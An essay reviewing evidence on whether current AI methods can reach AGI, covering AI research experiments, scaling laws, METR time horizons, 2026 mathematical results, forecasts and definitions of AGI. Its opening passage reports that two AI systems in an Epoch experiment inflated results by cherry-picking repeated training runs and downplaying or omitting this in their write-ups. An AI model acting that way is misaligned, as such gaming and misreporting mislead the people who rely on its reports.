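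On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. But it slowed training, and after Epoch adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both systems made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary only by luck, the best of 20 runs will typically be nearly two standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its own out.

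A lack of new ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, and in a separate test Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of the three models matched the original result. But Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded, and many human ideas for training methods fail, so a typical researcher with the same resources might not have matched SDPO either.

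In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems more freedom. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded Claude's paper on the conference's six-point scale. One received a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

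The systems did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault they met, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The systems' judgement was much worse. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

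They also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. One of these reviewers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but the systems mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the systems had misrepresented their results. The systems often gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

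AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is based on two papers, which is a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had done the work. Two members of the team also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about superintelligence, which could have influenced the study. But a second run of one experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, produced nearly all the same failures.

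These limits may not last. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### How the predictions have fared

Systems built with current methods can reason about interventions, despite claims that they cannot. One of the systems in Kirgis's study compared its method with a rival, gave both the same training budget, and abandoned its main claim when the rival did better. This is the kind of controlled experiment that the higher rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation require. The systems were bad at judging how much their experiments proved. The other system tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working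 signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

Bender and Koller's practical prediction has failed, at least for computing. When four rented machines kept crashing, one of the systems traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The castaway also needed help with a specific problem in a situation that mattered. But training provides the most feedback from outside language in programming, so this success doesn't show that text alone is enough. Bender and Koller's claim that such systems cannot learn meaning, whatever they do, can't be tested.

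The simple version of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has failed too, since systems can now work for days and correct many of their own mistakes. His main prediction still stands. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that led its ranking of AI capabilities. But LeCun's 2025 wording is hard to test, because companies no longer "just" scale up language models. If a system trained with reinforcement learning and equipped with tools reached AGI, he could credit something besides scaling.

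Marcus's general claim is vague in another way, because "unreliable" sets no threshold that a system could pass. AI systems still fail in unexpected places, but so do people. He made much more precise predictions in a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, in which he offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. These included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and translating any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The last prediction looks doubtful, because a new proof by OpenAI's models in October 2026 was available in such a form a day after its discovery. But one example doesn't show that AI can translate any proof, and the bet has three years left.

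## The case that current methods are enough

People who expect AGI from current methods argue from measurements and don't offer a proof either. Networks have become better at prediction as companies have spent more on training them, better prediction has brought new abilities, and some of those abilities now help build the next network. If this continues long enough, they reason, AI will match people at more and more kinds of task, and eventually at all of them.

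### Why prediction might be enough

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a "compressor" on a very large body of data. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor, because a program that predicts a text well needs to store only a little extra information to reproduce it exactly.

Predicting well can require more than memorization. There are 8.1 billion ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, too many to memorize from examples, so a network will predict the answers best if it learns to multiply. By the same reasoning, a network that predicted physicists' notes well enough would have to learn some physics. Sceptics such as Marcus would answer that the network may instead learn a shortcut that works only on common cases.

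Engineers measure how well a network predicts text by its "pretraining loss", also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The network is given the first three words, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The network's overall loss is the average over every token in a test text.

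### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources spent on training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and the number of adjustable numbers in the network, a result the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why buying more chips worked. A common form of the law is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α,

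where *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation. *E* is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent, because no reader can be sure what a writer will put next. Researchers find *A* and α by fitting the curve to experiments.

Suppose *E* and *A* are both 0.5 and α is 0.05.

| Computation | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.946 |
| 100 | 0.897 |
| 1,000 | 0.854 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the avoidable part of the loss. Because this pattern is regular, a company can fit a curve to cheap experiments and estimate the loss of a far larger network before paying for it. But at this rate, halving the avoidable loss takes about a million times as much computation.

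Besides adding computation, companies improve their methods and data, which lowers the loss for the same spending. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small networks using the published methods and public data of different years from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the data were worth a 12-fold increase in computation, and improvements in the models were worth a 3.7-fold increase. They tested the networks on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems.

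A scaling law predicts the loss, but not which abilities will come with it. If one token in a thousand determines whether a proof is right, a network that raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90% gains an important ability, yet its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Another network could lower its loss just as much by guessing punctuation slightly better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that when OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

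### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code kept out of training. The table gives the figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token that each loss implies.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
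|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A scaling law would predict a slowdown, because if computation grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, and the yearly falls get smaller.

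Something besides steady growth in computation must therefore have changed, unless the measurement is wrong. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. This explanation does not depend on AI systems having helped with the research, and it implies that the fast rate will end once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small and that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the early figures.

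The sevenfold figure also doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices do not show the same break. One of them is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output.

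Abilities can also rise while the loss stays still. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the capability of downloadable models at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best downloadable models overall. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't account for the second stage of training. This is good news for the optimists, because current methods can improve in two ways, and progress can continue when one of them stalls.

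### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures what finished systems can do by comparing them with people. It estimates a system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert would take to do it. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

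GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, though its chance of success varied among tasks of about that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time of the best systems' horizon as four months. At that rate, the horizon would double four times from GPT-5's level by December 2026, reaching about 37 hours, or roughly a working week.

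That last figure is an extrapolation, because the tasks have become too easy to measure the best systems accurately. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In January METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

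Equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The continued growth is more impressive because the later doublings were harder than some of the early ones.

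METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The gap was wider for the best model available on 1 September, which had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 in Google's.

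### The mathematical results of 2026

People already know how to do METR's tasks. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that nobody had solved before, so it had no existing solution to imitate.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. People had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only the year before. A computer could check the new proof in a language called Lean within a day of its discovery. OpenAI described the work in its post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

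Another OpenAI result contradicted what many specialists believed. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside researchers have since found their own proofs that the faster method works. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove that the minimum is 2.

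Some of these results involved more human work than others. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model, "with no human input", found the core of a new algorithm for the logic puzzle 3-SAT that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. People and AI worked together on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, so that proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. In every case, people had posed the problem, and the models had learned from the work of generations of mathematicians.

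These results refute the view that current methods can only return what was in the training data. Reinforcement learning helps explain why, because it rewards correct proofs rather than familiar ones. An automatic checker also makes rare successes useful. If a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include one, and the checker will identify it. No such checker exists to pick the best of 5,000 answers about how to settle a family quarrel.

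### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument for a short wait depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months.

| Work needed for each new improvement | Second | Third | Fourth |
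|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

In the last row, progress slows down even though AI makes researchers far more productive, so a large gain in productivity is not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that AI had more than doubled individual researchers' output, based on an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day. That estimate doesn't establish which row applies.

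METR tried to measure the overall effect by examining Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

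Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public data also has a rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning. AI agents were too weak to help much with research at the time. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the speedup was a single gain that need not lead to another.

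Direct tests of AI systems as researchers have also had mixed results. In Epoch AI's experiment, two systems fell far short of a recent training method devised by people. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. These tests count against the idea that the loop can already run without people, but they don't contradict METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, because an AI that needs human direction can still speed up the people who direct it.

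### Forecasts

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it would exceed most definitions of AGI.

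The group used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, filtered to match METR's findings | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's judgement about research, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

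The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share evidence and METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecasts more than anything else did. The group's record is also some reason for caution. By the group's calculation, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The model underestimated progress, which supports an earlier date, but a model that can be so wrong in one direction may be wrong in the other. In February 2026, Kwa had published a simpler model that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

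### Where the trends could mislead

Exponential growth can level off without warning. METR explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown in time horizons, but it would also see none shortly before a slowdown began.

One of the trends has already flattened once. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Proponents can reply that this episode supports them, since AI improved greatly in those years through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and pretraining then recovered. Progress is harder to stop in a field with several ways to improve than in one that depends on a single method. But finding one substitute doesn't guarantee finding another, and limits on chips, electricity or permission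 could affect all the methods at once.

The evidence also comes mostly from tasks where a computer can check the answer. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests, according to METR's *Notes*. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted such conditions.

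Proponents reply that the other areas are behind but moving in the same direction. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though at very different levels. If horizons on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on the benchmarks and both doubled every four months, real work would reach the benchmarks' current level in about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, but if the gap does keep growing, success in mathematics and programming will be a poor guide to when AI will match people in everything else.

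Even the boldest of these forecasts is a probability. A 35–65% chance before 2028 leaves at least a 35% chance that it will take longer. Someone who accepts that forecast may reasonably give a much higher figure for 2050, but would have to allow for unforeseen obstacles and a decision to stop, and no one can estimate either by extrapolating from past trends.

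## How the definition of success changes the conclusion

The forecasts with the shortest timelines are about AI that can do white-collar work, whereas the Ingenia Theorem is about AI that behaves like people. A system could do the work without behaving much like a person, so a forecaster and a sceptic may have different systems in mind when they disagree about AGI. Each assumes a *target region*, the set of systems that would count as success among all those a method could produce. How hard this region is to reach depends on its size and shape, and on the information the learner has about where it lies.

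### An example with ten-digit situations

Suppose each situation is a string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 situations, and the right response to each is either yes or no. A rule gives a response to every situation, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. The learner has to find the right one from examples.

If every rule is equally likely, examples teach a learner nothing about situations it hasn't seen. Suppose it has seen the answers to 512 of 1,024 situations. For each of the other 512, half of the rules that fit those examples give yes and half give no, so the learner can only guess. It can still score about 75% overall, by memorising the 512 answers it has seen and guessing about 256 of the others correctly.

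Now suppose the learner knows that the rule copies one of the ten digits. For example, the answer might be yes exactly when the fourth digit is 1. This leaves ten candidate rules. A wrong candidate agrees with the right one on half of all situations, so each random example has a 50% chance of eliminating it. After ten examples, each wrong candidate has a 1/1,024 chance of remaining. The expected number of wrong candidates remaining is therefore 9/1,024, or about 0.009, so ten examples are almost always enough for a perfect score.

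In both cases the target is a single rule out of 10³⁰⁸. The second learner succeeds because its search is limited to the tiny part of the space that contains the rule. This is why Guerzhoy emphasises inductive bias, arguing that human behaviour is highly structured, although nobody has defined its distribution mathematically.

Another way to make the task easier is to accept imperfect rules.

| Accuracy required | Share of all rules that qualify |
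|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10³⁰⁸ |
| 75% | Fewer than 1 in 10⁵⁹ |
| 60% | About 1 in 15 billion |
| 51% | About 1 in 4 |

A low standard does not by itself make a target easy to hit. A learner that picked rules blindly would hit the 51% target about one time in four, but only because the situations are so short. With twenty digits there are about a million situations, and 51% is more than 20 standard deviations above the average for a random rule, so almost no rule chosen blindly would qualify.

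### Four targets

People who talk about human-level AI may mean any of the following.

| Target | What counts as success | An argument against reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact emulation of a person | Doing what a particular person would do, by the same internal steps | Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems |
| Human-like behaviour | Responding as people might respond | The Ingenia Theorem, if it held for human behaviour |
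| Human-level performance by any means | Doing people's tasks as well as people do | Marcus's argument that networks generalise unreliably |
| Performance above human level | Doing better than any person | The "no free lunch" theorems, if the system must excel at every possible task |

In Rapaport's terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also uses the same method. Sorting a list illustrates the difference, because, as van Rooij and colleagues note, many different algorithms can do it, and brains, computers or even water pipes could carry them out. They conclude that psychologists cannot infer from behaviour alone how the mind works. For engineers, the same fact is encouraging, because there may be many ways to get the same result.

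Landgrebe and Smith's argument mostly concerns emulation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) restated it as the claim that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems one would have to model to produce AGI. That counts against human-level performance only if achieving it requires modelling those systems.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence (thinking the way people do) from human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do). A system could have either without the other. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company whose new AI cannot multiply 317 by 913. Its makers explain that the system is human-level and that most people can't do this either. A system that instantly answered 289,421 would be more capable but less like a person. A program that proves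 a theorem no person has proved, as OpenAI's models did in October 2026, is even less like a person.

Reinforcement learning often rewards results, such as correct proofs, rather than similarity to *D*, the distribution of human behaviour. Even when people rate a network's answers, their ratings train it to give answers they like to receive, which can be quite different from the answers they would give.

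Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human(-like or -level)" cognition as one target, but this matters less than it may seem because their theorem sets such a low standard. An AI that matched people at conversation would have to give acceptable replies far more often than a program that chose its replies at random, so it would meet that standard even if nobody had trained it to imitate people. If the theorem did hold for human behaviour, it would therefore rule out human-level AI as well as human-like AI.

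### Whether language models meet the theorem's standard

The same low standard makes the claim about existing systems easy to check. For written text, one can treat the preceding text as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. If there are 100,000 tokens, and a person might plausibly write any of 100 of them at a given point, a random guess is acceptable 0.1% of the time.

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 imply that its first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics gave the correct token a typical probability of 47%. This is a geometric mean, and the ordinary average can't be lower, so if the model sampled tokens from its own probabilities, it would pick the original token at least 47% of the time. That is 470 times the rate of random guessing in this example, even without counting other tokens a person might have written. Code is more predictable than conversation,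 and AI may have written some of OpenAI's sample, but neither is likely to explain such a large margin.

The evidence is even clearer for whole replies. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens. Even if 10³⁰ of them were acceptable, a random reply would succeed only once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. Yet Johnson reports, in an article for the University of California San Diego, that people who held text conversations with GPT-4.5 in a Turing test at the university judged it to be human 73% of the time. They would have been very unlikely to do so if its replies had been little better than random strings of tokens.

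Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that the systems that engineers produce "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". This is false for written language, so their inference from the theorem to existing systems fails there. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns methods that must learn every distribution and how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. Either human text isn't one of the hard distributions, or people write in situations too simple for the difficulty to appear.

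Defenders could answer that text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that real situations also include faces, tones of voice, physical surroundings and years of shared history. The figures above don't show that AI can deal with all of that. But van Rooij's group also argues that language alone is as hard to model as the whole of cognition. If systems can meet the standard for written language, that argument needs at least some qualification.

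### Tests of the decoy claim

Van Rooij and colleagues also answer with a prediction that rigorous tests would expose such systems as decoys. Studies from 2025 partly support this.

The Turing test result is an example. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as human much more often than they did actual humans. A perfect imitation would have done only as well as the people it imitated, so GPT-4.5 must have consistently behaved differently from them, in a way that better matched what the judges expected of a human.

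People and machines can agree on answers but reach them differently. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a 2025 experiment by Loru and colleagues in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to give confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't report how large this difference was. They also cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, in which models became unstable after minor changes to the data but stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests they may not have been using that information as a doctor would.

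These results show that the systems differ from people, which is a much weaker finding than that they fail the theorem's standard. That standard averages over situations as they arise in *D*, whereas a demanding test consists mostly of situations where a system is likely to fail. Suppose a system responds acceptably in all ordinary situations but never in unusual ones, which make up 1% of *D*. It would score 99% by the theorem's standard and zero on a test of only unusual situations. The zero would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the system barely beats chance across *D*.

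The decoy claim could also become impossible to refute. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. If researchers can dismiss every success as the result of a lenient test, no success will ever count against the claim. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree on a test before anyone ran it.

Researchers could draw 1,000 situations at random from a broad record of human life and collect one response to each from a person and one from the AI system. Expert judges, with no time limit, would then try to pick out the person's response in each pair. By guessing, the judges would be right about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. A score close to 500 would count strongly against the claim that rigorous tests can tell the systems apart from people, at least for the kinds of situation in the sample. A score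 of 900 would support the claim.

The theorem concerns what happens as situations take longer to describe, which also suggests a test. Researchers could measure how far a system beats chance when the description is 1,000 words long, then 10,000, then 100,000. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that performance "cannot scale up", so they should expect the margin to shrink towards zero. A margin that stayed about the same would be evidence against them, although tests over a limited range of lengths could not settle a claim about unlimited growth.

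Psychologists have more reason than companies to care about the results. A researcher who wants to replace human participants with an AI system needs it to reproduce human mistakes and hesitations as well as successes. An employer usually doesn't need the mistakes and hesitations. Judges could easily identify a system that never made an arithmetic mistake as a machine, but it could still do arithmetic at a human level.

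### Competing definitions of AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google, Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and he required that people could use them in essentially any activity that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions use quite different measures.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several definitions of human-level AI. Google DeepMind's scheme grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores an AI on whether it can match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, each worth 10% of the total. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system learns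 new skills. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Definition | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Level and range of performance | Leading language models on the first rung, "Emerging AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognition | GPT-4 at 27%, GPT-5 at 57% |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | 24% for the best entry in a 2025 competition |
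| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |

Aguilera Briones used these kinds of definitions to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. He did all the scoring himself, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. His more lasting point is that better evidence about AI systems won't end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

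Definitions of human-level AI that sound alike can set very different requirements, depending on whether a system has to do well on average or in every area. A system that scored full marks in nine of Hendrycks's ten areas and zero in long-term memory would score 90% overall, yet it might be useless in a job that lasted more than a day. If a system had a 90% chance of reaching human level in each area, and the areas were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of reaching human level in all ten.

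The term "human-level" also doesn't specify which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ greatly in ability, education and access to tools, and that there is no standard list of tasks for comparing them. An AI could surpass the average adult at law, medicine and physics while remaining worse than a specialist at each. An AI that matched the best specialist in every field would be more capable than any individual who has ever lived.

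Some researchers object to the word "general" itself. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered to their ancestors' survival. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but plays much worse than a program that is not particularly difficult to write. In their view, he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it.

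Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, has also described a task that he thinks no person could learn. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. LeCun argues that if a device scrambled these fibres in a fixed but random order, even from infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does. All the information would still arrive, but the brain's built-in tendency to treat neighbouring signals as neighbouring points would no longer help. Like the learner who knew that the ten-digit rule copied a digit, people depend on a suitable inductive bias.

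Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis replied that the brain is general, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny share of possible problems. These claims are compatible, since the brain could be general in principle and still be limited in practice. But if AGI had to learn every possible task well, neither people nor any machine could qualify.

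Goldfeder's group proposes replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can fill gaps in human abilities. This avoids the word "general", but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In January 2026, the writer Robin Sloan declared that AGI was already here because language models can do many things nobody specifically trained them to do (quoted in Willison, 2026). He used "general" to mean the opposite of single-purpose, so a system can meet his definition without being as good as people at most of what it does.

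Soon afterwards, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in more detail, in a comment for *Nature*, that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, they define general intelligence as ability across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability, because individual people lack most of these and we still call them intelligent. Nor do they require a body. Nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

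They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the last would disqualify nearly all humans. Their comment appeared before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, which make it harder to argue that AI has made no discoveries of its own.

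Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this definition is weaker than the original idea of AGI, which required flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings, and that companies increasingly train their systems on material similar to the benchmarks. They also dismissed AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly recombinations of existing techniques. The results of autumn 2026 have weakened their argument about mathematics, but not the one about reliability. Chen's group can fairly answer that people are unreliable too. Settling that dispute requires knowing whether the systems fail more often than people on tasks that people manage easily, which a list of successes can't show.

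Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a short letter to *Nature*. He argues that we know language models work by predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. On his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so a machine whose mechanism we knew could never qualify, however capable it was. By the same test, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Vannacci grants that AGI is possible in principle, but almost no system could pass his test.

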